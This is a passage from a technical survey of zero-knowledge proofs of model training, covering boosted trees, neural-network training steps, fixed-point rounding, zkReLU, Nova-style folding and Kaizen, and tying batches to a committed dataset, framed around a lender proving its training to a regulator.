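Borrower $j$ contributes $v_j$ to group $a_j$, and $T_i$ is the total for group $i$. This method was three to four times as fast as proving every update to a table of running totals.

The proof is interactive and uses vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE). For each secret value $x$, the lender holds a tag $M$ and the regulator holds a key $K$ and a secret number $\Delta$, with $M = K + x\Delta$. The lender cannot change $x$ without guessing $\Delta$. The tags are quick to produce, but only the regulator who took part can rely on them, because anyone who knows the keys could forge them.

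### Accuracy and speed of ZKBoost

ZKBoost certifies a fixed-point version of XGBoost, which uses straight segments in place of the smooth curve that turns scores into probabilities. In every test of two-way classification, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the ordinary version's. On Adult, a census dataset, the fixed-point version did worse by 0.7 to 1 point in all four settings, while on the credit-card data it did slightly better in three settings out of four. Melissaris and colleagues attribute the differences to statistical error, but this doesn't fit the Adult results, because they report negligible variation between runs.

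They timed proofs for 100 trees of depth 5, using one thread and less than 1 GB of memory.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Time on a fast local network | Time on a slower, long-distance network | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 18.7 min | 31.9 min | 52 GB |
| Credit-card default | 30,001 | 23 | 21.8 min | 37.6 min | 61 GB |
| Forest cover | 50,000 | 54 | 52.5 min | 93.2 min | 154 GB |

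The credit-card dataset has about 50 times as many records as the breast cancer dataset, yet its proof took only 17% longer. A likely reason is that the number of candidate splits doesn't depend on the number of records. With 54 features and 128 thresholds per feature, every node has 6,912 candidate splits.

Proving takes roughly 6,000 times as long as training with ordinary XGBoost, which took 0.22 seconds on the credit-card data. It takes only about 190 times as long as training the fixed-point version, which took 6.8 seconds, but that version is an unoptimized Python prototype, so the lower figure understates the overhead. The amount of data exchanged is a bigger drawback. The two sides exchange thousands of times more data than the few megabytes in the credit-card dataset.

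Sparrow, an earlier system for ordinary decision trees and random forests, makes the opposite trade-off, with succinct proofs that anyone can check but that reveal the shape of the trees. Melissaris and colleagues compared it with a version of their own system simplified to prove the training of random forests. On 262,144 records, Sparrow took 155 minutes, while theirs took 26 minutes on the fast network and 53 on the slow one.

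### When the constraints are wrong

As the previous section noted, a proof guarantees only that its own equations hold, so incorrect training can pass verification if a constraint is missing. Such a constraint is easy to miss when comparing two gains in ZKBoost. The lender splits their difference into bits, and the top bit indicates whether the difference is negative. If the prime is $2^{61} - 1$, a string of 61 ones also represents zero, and its top bit is 1. Without a further check, a lender could make a tie look like a negative difference. With other primes, more numbers have two representations, and a cheating lender might get a split accepted even though another has a higher gain. Melissaris and colleagues prevent this with a few extra constraints.

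Sharma found a more basic omission in a verifier for linear regression. At each step, the lender commits to a list of prediction errors and proves that the gradient is the sum of each error times the matching feature. The verifier checked this sum, but not that the errors were the predictions minus the labels.

Suppose two records have a single feature, equal to 1 and 2, and labels 3 and 6. If the weight starts at 0, both predictions are 0, the errors are −3 and −6, and the gradient is −3 × 1 − 6 × 2 = −15. A cheating lender could commit to errors of 5 and 5 and claim a gradient of 15. Sumcheck would accept this because 5 × 1 + 5 × 2 is 15, and the weight would move in the wrong direction. The labels would have no effect on the result. Tests with honest proofs would not have exposed the problem, since an honest lender passes with or without the missing check.

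Sharma's fix compares the two sides at a random point $r$:

$$\text{err}(r) = \sum_j w_j X_j(r) - y(r)$$

Here $\text{err}$, $X_j$ and $y$ are the multilinear extensions of the errors, the $j$-th feature and the labels. In the example, the right-hand side is $-3 - 3r$, while the cheating lender's errors make the left-hand side 5 for every $r$. At $r = 4$ the verifier would compare 5 with −15 and reject. The two sides agree at only one value of $r$, out of about $2^{255}$ in the field. Logistic regression needs more checks of this kind, because Sharma approximates its curve with a cubic and the lender must also prove that the squares and cubes of the scores are correct.

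The protocol commits to the data by column for the proof of training, and by record for the test of whether the data came from the bank. It does not prove that the two commitments contain the same data, so a company could train on stolen records and submit records that were not stolen for the comparison. Sharma assumes that the two match and makes proving it the first priority for future work. Garg and colleagues do prove that their row and column copies agree, and the data checks that include this proof are the slowest of the parts they timed.

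## Proving one training step of a neural network

A neural network has several layers of weights with a nonlinear function between them, unlike a logistic regression model, which has only one layer. Each training step has to backpropagate the gradient through all of the network's layers.

### The equations of one step

Take a network with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$. The matrix $X$ has one row per borrower, and $Y$ lists the outcomes. The forward pass computes

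$$Z_1 = XW_1, \qquad A_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(Z_1), \qquad Z_2 = A_1W_2$$

where $Z_2$ holds the predictions. If the loss is half the squared error, the backward pass computes

$$G_2 = Z_2 - Y, \qquad \nabla W_2 = A_1^{\top}G_2, \qquad H = G_2W_2^{\top}$$

$$G_1 = H \odot [Z_1 \ge 0], \qquad \nabla W_1 = X^{\top}G_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and $[Z_1 \ge 0]$ is a mask of 1s and 0s that sets the gradient to zero wherever ReLU set a negative input to zero. The update then subtracts $\eta\,\nabla W_1$ from $W_1$ and $\eta\,\nabla W_2$ from $W_2$.

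Suppose the batch is a single borrower with features (2, 1) who defaulted, so the outcome is 1, and the starting weights are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $Z_1$ is (1, −1.5), ReLU turns it into (1, 0), and the prediction is 0.5. The error $G_2$ is −0.5, so $\nabla W_2$ is (−0.5, 0) and $H$ is (−0.25, −0.5). The mask sets the second entry of $H$ to zero, so only the first column of $W_1$ has a nonzero gradient, (−0.5, −0.25). With a learning rate of 0.1, that column becomes (0.3, 0.525) and $W_2$ becomes (0.55, 1). The prediction for the same borrower rises to about 0.62.

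The prover needs a different tool for each kind of equation:

| Part of the step | Method of proof |
|---|---|
| Five matrix products | Sumcheck |
| Subtracting $Y$ | Arithmetic on the commitments |
| Multiplying by the mask | Sumcheck |
| Finding the sign of each entry of $Z_1$ | Lookup or bit decomposition |
| Rounding after each product | Lookup or bit decomposition |
| Updating the weights | Arithmetic on the commitments, plus rounding |

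A network with $L$ layers has $L$ matrix products in the forward pass and $2L - 1$ in the backward pass, because training does not use the gradient with respect to the input data. The transposes need no separate proof, because the multilinear extension of $W_2^{\top}$ at $(i, j)$ equals that of $W_2$ at $(j, i)$. The prover can therefore use one commitment to $W_2$ for both passes, instead of the two matching copies that Garg and colleagues used.

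The subtractions take little computation if the commitments are additive. Adding two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two values, so the regulator can compute a commitment to $Z_2 - Y$ without help from the lender.

ReLU is harder because "greater than zero" has no simple polynomial form in a finite field. With bit decomposition, the prover writes the number in binary, shows that every bit $b$ satisfies $b(b-1) = 0$ and that the bits together encode the number, then reads the sign from the top bit. A lookup replaces the bits with a table, but a table covering every 32-bit number would have more than four billion rows, so designers split large numbers into smaller pieces. Liang and colleagues use sumchecks for the matrix products in a language model's forward pass and lookups for functions such as softmax. In their scheme, the auditor recomputes each lookup table instead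 of accepting the developer's version.

### Working in fixed point

With a unit of 1/256, the number 1.5 becomes 384 and 0.75 becomes 192. Their product is 73,728, which the prover divides by 256 to get 288. This represents 288/256, or 1.125, which is the product of 1.5 and 0.75.

Rounding affects small numbers more. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.02, the weight should change by 0.0002. In units of 1/256, the learning rate and gradient round to 3 and 5. Their product is 15, and 15/256 rounds to zero, so the weight does not change. In units of 1/65,536, they round to 655 and 1,311, and the rescaled product is 13 units, or about 0.000198. Even with this finer unit, a gradient below about 0.00076 leaves the weight unchanged at the same learning rate. Floating-point numbers avoid most of this problem because their unit shrinks with the number.

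Random rounding partly solves this problem. If the prover rounded 15/256 up to 1 about 6% of the time, the weight would move by the right amount on average. The random masks used by Garg and colleagues already have this effect. In other systems, the prover would need extra committed randomness for every weight at every step.

Always rounding in the same direction causes a different error. If the prover always drops the remainder, each update is off by half a unit on average, and these errors add up. With a unit of 1/65,536, that would shift a weight by about 0.08 over 10,000 steps. Rounding to the nearest unit avoids this drift.

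Proving floating-point arithmetic directly would remove the problem at a very high price. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compares the two for one block of a 14-billion-parameter language model making a prediction from one token. It estimates 33.87 hours for the floating-point proof and measures 95.46 seconds for the integer proof. The two figures come from different proof systems, so the number format may not explain the whole gap, but floating point does need extra constraints for exponents, normalization and rounding. (A later section covers newer proofs of the floating-point operations that training hardware performs.)

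### Overflow and rescaling

A finer unit makes the integers larger, and in a finite field an integer that grows too large wraps around. Some newer proof systems use the prime $2^{31} - 1$. At a unit of 1/65,536, the product of 1.5 and 0.75 is 98,304 × 49,152 = 4,831,838,208, which is more than twice this prime. Modulo the prime, it becomes 536,870,914, and rescaling gives 8,192 units, or 0.125 instead of 1.125, even though all of the field equations hold.

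Larger fields delay overflow. As *Bionetta* (2025) explains, the product of two numbers with 16 fractional bits has 32 fractional bits. If the prover never rescaled, each layer would add another 16, and after 15 layers the fractional bits alone would fill a 256-bit field. *Bionetta* notes that an earlier tool for converting networks into equations did not solve overflow in deep networks.

The prover therefore rescales after each matrix product, using the equation from the first section with a range check on the quotient and the remainder. It can add up all the terms of each output entry before rescaling, so multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about a billion multiplications but only about a million rescalings.

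Sumcheck proves multiplications with so little computation that rounding can take up most of the proving time. *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* addressed this by replacing the field with a ring, a number system in which division may fail but a number's digits are easier to extract. On a chain of 128 × 128 matrix products 12 deep, this was about a hundred times as fast as the existing version of GKR.

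Another way to handle rounding is to accept answers that are nearly right. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds up an error budget for fixed-point arithmetic and accepts each weight if it falls within a set tolerance. This is convenient for an honest lender, but it lets a dishonest one shift the weights slightly at each step, which an exact rounding rule would prevent. With a tolerance of 1/65,536 per step, a lender could move any weight by about 0.15 over 10,000 steps.

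### zkReLU

ReLU and rescaling both require the prover to break a number into parts, and the backward pass needs the same sign as the forward pass. *zkDL* combines these jobs in a protocol called zkReLU. Let $2^R$ be the scale and $Q$ the number of bits allowed for a rescaled value. For each entry $Z$ of an unscaled matrix product, the prover commits to a sign bit $B$, a magnitude $Z''$ and a remainder $r$ that satisfy

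$$Z = 2^R Z'' - 2^{Q+R-1}B + r$$

The ReLU output is then $(1 - B)\,Z''$. In the backward pass, the prover splits the incoming gradient $H$ into a rescaled value $H'$ and a remainder, and the outgoing gradient is $(1 - B)\,H'$. Because both formulas use the same committed bit $B$, the prover cannot switch a unit on for the prediction and off for the gradient.

The second hidden unit in the example had the value −1.5. With $R = 8$ and $Q = 16$, the unscaled value is −98,304, and the only valid split has $B = 1$, $Z'' = 32{,}384$ and $r = 0$:

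$$256 \times 32{,}384 - 8{,}388{,}608 = -98{,}304$$

The gradient that reaches this unit is −0.5, or −128 after rescaling, and multiplying by $1 - B = 0$ removes it.

A lender that wanted the gradient to pass could try to claim $B = 0$. That would raise the right-hand side by 8,388,608, which the lender would have to offset by changing $Z''$ and $r$. But $Z''$ must lie between 0 and 32,767 and $r$ between −128 and 127, so together they can change the total by at most 8,388,607, one less than needed. This argument depends on the range checks and a field much larger than $2^{Q+R}$, so that the values don't wrap around.

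zkReLU checks the ranges of all the numbers together, because checking them one at a time would produce a large proof. It stacks the numbers from all layers, writes them in binary, and uses random coefficients to merge all the conditions on the bits into one inner product. The size of the proof then grows only with the logarithm of the length of the vectors. The prover must commit to every bit before it learns the random coefficients, because otherwise it could choose false bits that satisfy the merged equation.

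### Proving layers and steps in parallel

GKR normally works backwards through a circuit, so each layer's sumcheck cannot start until the following layer's is finished. ReLU and rescaling break this chain because they are not polynomials. *zkDL* uses these breaks to treat each layer as a separate small circuit, whose inputs and outputs are fixed because the prover has already committed to the values on either side of each ReLU.

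These circuits do not depend on each other, so the prover can work on all of them at once. It stacks the corresponding matrices from all layers into one larger array, with the layer number as an extra coordinate, and runs one sumcheck with the same random numbers for every layer. For eight layers, the layer number adds three binary variables. If the layers differ in size, the prover pads the smaller ones with zeros.

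The circuit design in *zkDL*, called FAC4DNN, also does this across training steps. Training must run in order, because step 101 needs the weights from step 100. But once the run is over, the lender has all the intermediate values and can prove both steps at the same time. To do this, the lender has to store or recompute those values and commit to them.

In an early version of *zkDL*, layer-by-layer proofs reached 200 to 300 kilobytes as the networks got deeper. The combined proof stayed under 30 kilobytes, even for a 16-layer network with more than 200 million weights.

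### How fast zkDL is

The later version of *zkDL* runs on graphics processors and proves one update of an 8-layer network with 10 million parameters in less than a second, using a batch of 64. This is the figure to compare with other systems because it covers the complete design. The early version ran on two 32-core server processors with 256 GB of memory. For a two-layer network with 33 million parameters, it took 11 seconds with a batch of 64 and 25 seconds with a batch of 128.

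University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, a project page by one of the system's designers, gives a third proving time that is harder to reconcile with the others, at one minute per update for 10 million parameters. For a lender, a run of 10,000 steps would take under three hours to prove at one second per step, but almost a week at one minute per step.

Proving a training step is far slower than running it. One step of such a network takes roughly four billion arithmetic operations, which a graphics processor doing ten trillion operations a second would finish in about 0.4 milliseconds. If the proof takes close to a second, proving the step takes more than 2,000 times as long as running it.

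The early version also compared zkReLU with ordinary bit decomposition inside a general sumcheck. For a two-layer network with 256 units per layer and a batch of 16, zkReLU took 0.14 seconds and the baseline took 200 seconds. That baseline was weak because its running time grew with the square of the number of activations. Better general-purpose lookup arguments now exist, and the Waterloo page describes zkReLU as superseded by tlookup, which the same group built for language models.

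The weight update may add more than these figures suggest. The equations in the early version stop at the gradients $\nabla W$, but multiplying each gradient by the learning rate produces a number that needs rounding. If the eight layers are equally wide, a network with 10 million weights has about 1,100 units per layer. A batch of 64 then produces around half a million activations, so there are about 20 weights to round for every activation. A larger batch lowers this ratio because it adds activations but not weights.

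### Momentum and Adam

Few people train large networks with plain gradient descent. Momentum keeps a running total $u$ of past gradients and moves the weights along it:

$$u \leftarrow \mu u + g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta u$$

Here $g$ is the current gradient and $\mu$ is a constant such as 0.9. This adds one committed number per weight and one rounding per step to the proof.

Adam is more demanding. It keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides one by the square root of the other:

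$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2$$

$$w \leftarrow w - \tilde{\alpha}\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}, \qquad \tilde{\alpha} = \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t}}$$

*TENNOR* (2026), a system that trains networks inside trusted hardware, uses this form, which moves Adam's usual corrections into the learning rate $\tilde{\alpha}$. The form also suits a proof because $\tilde{\alpha}$ depends only on the step number $t$ and the public settings, so the regulator can compute its square root and division without a proof.

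The prover still has to handle $\sqrt{v}$ and the division for every weight. It can prove that 3 is the whole-number square root of 10 by showing that $3^2 \le 10 < 4^2$, which takes two range checks. To prove that 17 divided by 5, rounded down, is 3, it shows that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 and that the remainder is at least 0 and less than 5. The divisor is secret and differs from weight to weight, so the prover can't look the remainder up in a fixed table. Instead, it shows that $r$ and $b - 1 - r$ are both small and nonnegative, where $r$ is the remainder and $b$ is the divisor. Including the roundings in both averages, Adam needs about five rounding or range-checking operations per weight, compared with one for plain gradient descent.

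Adam also needs a finer fixed-point unit. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a gradient of 0.02 adds 0.0000004 to $v$. In units of 1/65,536, that is 0.026, which rounds to zero. The usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ also rounds to zero, so the prover would divide by zero. In units of $1/2^{32}$, the two numbers round to 1,718 and 43 and the calculation works, but every range check on $v$ has to cover more bits.

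Little has been published on proving a training step. *zkDL* sets out the gradients, and Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), proves steps of mini-batch gradient descent. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a lookup table, with linear interpolation between entries, for $1/\sqrt{\hat{v}+\epsilon}$, which is nearly the term that Adam requires. Liang and colleagues' proof covers neither the optimizer nor the backward pass. A lender that trained with Adam could not use a proof of plain gradient descent, because the two rules produce different weights from the same data.

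### Accuracy lost to fixed point

A proof of fixed-point training is of little use to a lender if the resulting model is noticeably worse. The best measurements are for boosted trees, where Melissaris and colleagues found differences of up to one percentage point. Trees tolerate rounding well, since a small error often leaves the choice of split unchanged. In a deep network, rounding errors pass through every layer and carry over from one training step to the next.

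For neural networks, the evidence is mostly indirect. The early version of *zkDL* trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with a unit of 1/65,536 and values limited to between −32,768 and 32,768. No value overflowed, so the range was wide enough, but a run can avoid overflow and still lose small gradients. The experiments measured proving time and proof size, not whether this happened. The Waterloo page lists deep learning under fixed-point arithmetic as future work. A lender would be wise to train its own model with and without fixed-point arithmetic and compare the results before paying for a proof.

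### Backpropagation in a virtual machine

*zkDL* relies on equations designed by hand for one kind of network. In *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation*, Ray and El Jazmi (2025) take a more general approach by writing backpropagation as a program in Rust, an ordinary programming language, and running it inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This machine executes a program one simple instruction at a time and proves that each instruction followed from the state before it. The constraints describe the machine, so they stay the same when the program changes.

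This makes new features much easier to add. Supporting Adam would take a few more lines of code, whereas *zkDL* would need new equations. The approach also guards against missing checks like the one Sharma found. If the program computes the prediction errors, the proof automatically covers that computation. The regulator still has to read the program and trust the machine's constraints.

Ray and El Jazmi use fixed-point numbers to reduce the work. Their system extends an earlier one for differentially private linear regression and uses cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. They report that the prover's time grows linearly and the verifier's logarithmically.

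However, the work of proving a program in a virtual machine grows linearly with the number of instructions it runs, and a neural network needs a very large number. The program has to carry out every multiplication in a matrix product, as well as fetch the numbers and store the results. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes billions of instructions, all of which must be proved. Sumcheck proves the same product with work roughly proportional to the few million entries in the matrices. Unless it has a special instruction for matrix products, a virtual machine is therefore better suited to small models, or to irregular parts of training such as choosing batches.

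### Hiding the architecture

Like most proofs of training, *zkDL* reveals the shape of the network. In *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) aim to hide it. They describe a network as a graph in which each node is one matrix operation, such as a product, a sum or an activation function, and the prover commits to both the graph and the weights.

The proof then has two stages. In the first, the prover starts with a claim about the output and reduces it, node by node, to claims about the inputs and weights, much as GKR does. The record of this stage would reveal the graph, so in the second stage the prover instead sends a short proof that the record is valid. For $M$ operations on $n \times n$ matrices, the prover's time is $O(Mn^2)$, and the proof's size and checking time are $O(\log(Mn))$. Multiplying two such matrices in the ordinary way takes about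 $n^3$ operations, so for large enough matrices, proving should take less time than the computation.

The measurements released with the code for *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (2025) are far from that point. The test network had 1,024 layers and about 1.07 billion weights, and ran on a cloud server with 64 virtual processors:

| | 8-bit numbers | 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Computation without a proof | 3.53 s | 4.64 s |
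| Committing to the weights | 1,277 s | 1,361 s |
| Committing to the graph | 747 s | 737 s |
| Making the proof | 2,091 s | 2,211 s |
| Checking the proof | 0.17 s | 0.17 s |
| Proof size | 99 KB | 99 KB |
| Peak memory | 87 GB | 104 GB |

With 8-bit numbers, making the proof took almost 600 times as long as the computation. One reason is that the network processed a single input, so each layer multiplied a matrix by a vector. That takes only about $n^2$ operations, whereas the method's advantage is in proving the product of two matrices with fewer than the roughly $n^3$ operations needed to compute it. A training batch of a thousand examples would be a fairer test. Doubling the number of bits added only 6% to the proving time, which is encouraging because training needs the extra precision.

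The test covered a forward pass, with no gradients or weight update. The backward pass uses the same kinds of matrix operation, so the method should extend to it, with roughly three times as many products. The commitments would be a bigger obstacle, because the weights change at every step and the 1,277-second commitment would have to be repeated each time. The commitment to the graph could stay the same.

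A hidden graph also makes the statement harder to interpret. The backward pass has to match the forward pass layer by layer, or the values it computes are not gradients. A regulator who knows the architecture can check this by reading the equations. One who sees only a commitment to the graph would need a further proof that the backward pass computes the derivative of the forward pass, and that no extra node adds a matrix of the lender's choosing to the weights.

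## Joining thousands of step proofs into one

A proof of one training step shows that the step turned one set of weights into the next. To cover a run of 10,000 steps, the lender could hand over 10,000 of these proofs. The proof for step $t$ would refer to a commitment $c_{t-1}$ to the old weights and a commitment $c_t$ to the new ones, and it would show that

$$w_t = F(w_{t-1}, b_t)$$

where $F$ is the training step and $b_t$ is the batch. The regulator would check every proof, and would also check that each one starts from the commitment with which the previous one ended, so that the lender can't splice different runs together. All the proofs must also refer to the same commitment to the dataset.

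This is sound, but the total proof size and checking time grow in proportion to the length of the run. Even Sharma's tiny credit model would need 800 megabytes of proofs. The *VeriDP* paper on proving differentially private training (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the burden also multiplies when many participants each train a copy of the model. The combined proofs in *zkDL* shrink the total, but the lender has to keep the intermediate values of every step it combines.

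### Proofs that check earlier proofs

Incrementally verifiable computation (IVC) gives the lender one proof that it updates after every step. Let $z_t$ be the state after step $t$. For a training run, the state could hold the step number, the Merkle root of the dataset, a commitment to the starting weights and a commitment to the current weights. The proof $\Pi_t$ then establishes two facts:

1. Training step $t$ leads from $z_{t-1}$ to $z_t$.
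2. The verifier's algorithm accepts $\Pi_{t-1}$ as a proof about $z_{t-1}$.

The lender can prove that the verifier accepted the previous proof because a verifier is a program, which the lender can write as constraints. If $\Pi_3$ is valid, then so was $\Pi_2$, and so was $\Pi_1$, so the regulator only checks the last proof. A lender that edited the weights after step 5,000 would have no valid proof for the edited state, and so could not make one for step 5,001 or any later step.

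The chain needs a fixed beginning. In VeriDP, the first proof shows that the lender knows starting weights that match a published commitment. Every later state carries that commitment and the Merkle root of the dataset, so the lender can't replace either partway through training.

The lender also doesn't have to fix the number of training steps in advance. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, every step ends with a commitment to the current model and a proof of the whole run up to that point, so the lender can stop when the model stops improving. But this also gives the lender a valid proof for each of 10,000 successive models, and it could pick the one that looks best on a fairness test. To prevent this, a regulator has to set the number of steps, or a stopping rule, beforehand.

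IVC shortens the proof but doesn't reduce the work of producing it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) points out that proving the whole process takes work that grows linearly with the number of steps. IVC adds to this work because the lender must also prove the verifier's computation at each step. Cryptographers call this extra work the recursion overhead, and most research on IVC has tried to reduce it.

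### Recursion, accumulation, folding and aggregation

The four main ways of joining proofs differ in how much checking the prover does at each step and how much it leaves to the end.

| Method | At each step | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full recursion | Make a complete proof, which includes a full check of the previous proof | Nothing more |
| Accumulation | Make a proof, do the easy checks on the previous one, and merge its hard checks into a running total | One hard check |
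| Folding | Merge the step's equations into a running claim, without making a proof of them first | One full proof of the running claim |
| Plain aggregation | Make a separate proof | Combine all the proofs in one batch |

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes an accumulation scheme as three algorithms. A prover merges each new proof into a running total called the accumulator, a verifier checks each merge with little work, and a "decider" runs the one computationally heavy check on the final accumulator. Adding $N$ proofs one at a time takes $N$ merges in a row. Chen and colleagues turn each proof into its own accumulator, so that any two can merge and many pairs can merge in parallel. With 1,024 proofs, this takes 10 rounds of merging instead of 1,023. Parallel merging made their proofs of model predictions up to six times as fast to produce, but they did not test it on training.

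Researchers use the names inconsistently. Chen and colleagues describe accumulation as folding several proofs into one, and other researchers use "folding" for almost any method of combining proofs. Folding in the table's narrower sense comes from *Nova*, by Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla.

### How folding works

Nova starts from a standard way of writing constraints. The prover lists all the values in a computation in one vector $Z$, made up of the secret values, the public values and the constant 1. Three public matrices then pick out the values that each constraint uses:

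$$(AZ) \odot (BZ) = CZ$$

For the rounding constraint $x \cdot y = 65{,}536 \cdot z + r$ from the first section, the row of $A$ selects $x$, the row of $B$ selects $y$, and the row of $C$ computes $65{,}536 \cdot z + r$. Every training step repeats the same calculation, so the matrices stay the same and only $Z$ changes.

The lender has two vectors, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, from two steps, and wants to replace them with a single vector. The obvious choice is $Z = Z_1 + rZ_2$ for a random number $r$, but this breaks the equation. Multiplying out the left side gives

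$$AZ_1 \odot BZ_1 + r\,(AZ_1 \odot BZ_2 + AZ_2 \odot BZ_1) + r^2\,(AZ_2 \odot BZ_2)$$

The middle term mixes the two steps and matches nothing on the right. The last term has a factor of $r^2$, but the right side has only $r$. The constant 1 has also become $1 + r$.

Kothapalli and colleagues therefore relax the equation by adding a number $u$ and an error vector $E$:

$$(AZ) \odot (BZ) = u\,(CZ) + E$$

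An ordinary step has $u = 1$ and $E = 0$, and $u$ also takes the place of the constant 1 in $Z$. When the lender combines two claims, it sets $u = u_1 + ru_2$. The right side then contains

$$u\,(CZ) = u_1CZ_1 + r\,(u_1CZ_2 + u_2CZ_1) + r^2u_2CZ_2$$

Subtracting this from the expanded left side, and using the fact that both original claims hold, leaves

$$E = E_1 + rT + r^2E_2$$

$$T = AZ_1 \odot BZ_2 + AZ_2 \odot BZ_1 - u_1CZ_2 - u_2CZ_1$$

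The vector $T$ is the cross term. The lender must commit to it before it learns $r$.

Take a computation with the single constraint $a \cdot b = c$. One step has 2 × 3 = 6 and the next has 4 × 5 = 20. The cross term is 2 × 5 + 4 × 3 − 20 − 6 = −4. If $r$ is 10, the folded values are

$$a = 42, \quad b = 53, \quad c = 206, \quad u = 11, \quad E = -40$$

and the relaxed equation holds, because 42 × 53 = 2,226 and 11 × 206 − 40 = 2,226.

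If the lender instead claims that 4 × 5 = 21, the folded $c$ becomes 216. Since 11 × 216 = 2,376, $E$ would have to be −150 and $T$ would have to be −15. For a general $r$, $T$ would have to be $-5 - r$ to hide the false claim. The lender must commit to $T$ before learning $r$, so it would have to guess $r$, and in a 255-bit field it has practically no chance of guessing correctly.

With additive commitments such as Pedersen's, the verifier can compute a commitment to the folded $Z$ and $E$ from the commitments to the originals and to $T$, without seeing the vectors themselves. This takes very little work, whatever the size of the step. In Nova, the constraints for each new step include this calculation, which folds the previous step into the running claim. Kothapalli and colleagues count about 20,000 constraints for it, roughly 60% of which come from multiplying two curve points by $r$.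 By their comparison, full recursion needs more than ten times as many constraints with the shortest kind of proof, and more than a hundred times as many with a kind that needs no trusted setup. Halo, an early accumulation scheme, needs over seven times as many.

After the last step, the lender still has to prove the final claims. Until it does, its running proof contains secret values and is as large as the step itself. The lender proves the claims with an ordinary succinct proof, which hides the values and shrinks the result to 8 or 9 kilobytes. On a 16-core machine, for a step of about a million constraints, folding took about a second and the final proof about 25 seconds.

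### Folding a training step

Nobody appears to have published measurements of Nova-style folding on the training of a network with millions of weights. Nova's own figures suggest that time and memory are the obstacles. The network in *zkDL*, with 10 million weights and a batch of 64, needs about two billion multiplications per step, and in Nova's format each multiplication normally needs its own constraint. At a microsecond per constraint, folding one step would take more than half an hour, and a list of two billion 32-byte values would fill 64 gigabytes of memory. *zkDL* proves such a step in under a second on a graphics processor, largely because sumcheck doesn't require commitments to the individual products.

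Nova's small overhead matters most when the step is small. When a training step takes two billion constraints, it makes little difference whether the recursion adds 20,000 or 2 million. *HyperNova* (2023) extends folding to more flexible constraints and needs one large commitment calculation per step instead of Nova's two, but that calculation still covers every variable in the constraint system. A promising approach is to use sumcheck for the matrix products and fold only the much smaller claims that remain, which is close to what Kaizen does.

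### Kaizen

Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, first makes a GKR-style proof of one step of mini-batch gradient descent. As usual with GKR, a few claims about committed polynomials, such as the old and new weights, are left to check. Kaizen then composes the step proofs recursively, so each new proof also shows that the previous one passes verification.

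The verifier in a GKR-style proof follows the sumcheck rounds and checks the values of committed polynomials. Following the rounds takes a little field arithmetic and some hashing, which are easy to write as constraints. The polynomial checks are much harder to express, and doing them in full at every step would make up a large part of the recursion overhead. Kaizen reduces this overhead with aggregatable polynomial commitments, which let the prover merge several checks.

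The principle resembles folding. If the lender claims that $f(7) = 12$ and $g(7) = 5$, the verifier can pick a random $r$ and ask only whether $f + rg$ equals $12 + 5r$ at 7. If either claim is false, the combined claim is almost certainly false too. The prover can merge the combined claim with the claims from the next step and postpone the computationally intensive check. Kaizen therefore uses recursion for the sumchecks and something like accumulation for the commitments.

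Kaizen took 22 minutes per step to prove the training of VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, using a batch size of 16. The final proof was 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of training steps. Generic recursion would have taken 43 times as long, or almost 16 hours per step, and used at least 224 times as much memory. These figures come from the February 2024 preprint, and later work cites about 15 minutes per step for Kaizen.

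Kaizen's 1.36-megabyte proof saves space only on runs longer than about 45 steps, if each separate step proof is the size that the early version of *zkDL* produced, just under 30 kilobytes. Over 10,000 steps, separate proofs of that size would total around 300 megabytes, more than 200 times as much as Kaizen's.

Recursion clearly accounts for some, but not all, of the gap between 22 minutes and *zkDL*'s one second. VGG-11 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at many positions in an image and so does far more arithmetic per weight. *zkDL*'s figure also comes from a graphics processor. Recursion adds proving time for the lender at every step so that the regulator can check a single proof.

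### Tying each batch to the dataset

Proving that each step is correct does little good if the lender can use records from outside the committed dataset. In VeriDP, the lender proves at each step that every record in the batch has a valid Merkle path to the root in the recursive state. For a dataset of 262,144 records, each path takes 18 hashes, so a batch of 16 requires 288 hashes inside the proof. The widely used SHA-256 takes more than 20,000 constraints per hash, while some recent hash functions designed for use inside proofs take a few hundred.

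Merkle paths show only that the records belong to the dataset. The lender could still train on only the records it prefers, so the proof must also show that each batch was derived from the committed seed. VeriDP carries a batch index in its state and uses the same index to derive the random noise for that step, so the lender can't pair one batch with the noise meant for another.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested VeriDP on three networks, using one core of a laptop processor and 20 batches each:

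| | Two-layer network | Small convolutional network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 101,770 | 421,642 | 11.2 million |
| Total proving time | 53 s | 218 s | 5,163 s |
| Part spent on weight updates | 21 s | 90 s | 2,891 s |
| Final proof | 3.93 KB | 4.08 KB | 4.08 KB |
| Verification | 3.2 ms | 2.4 ms | 5.0 ms |

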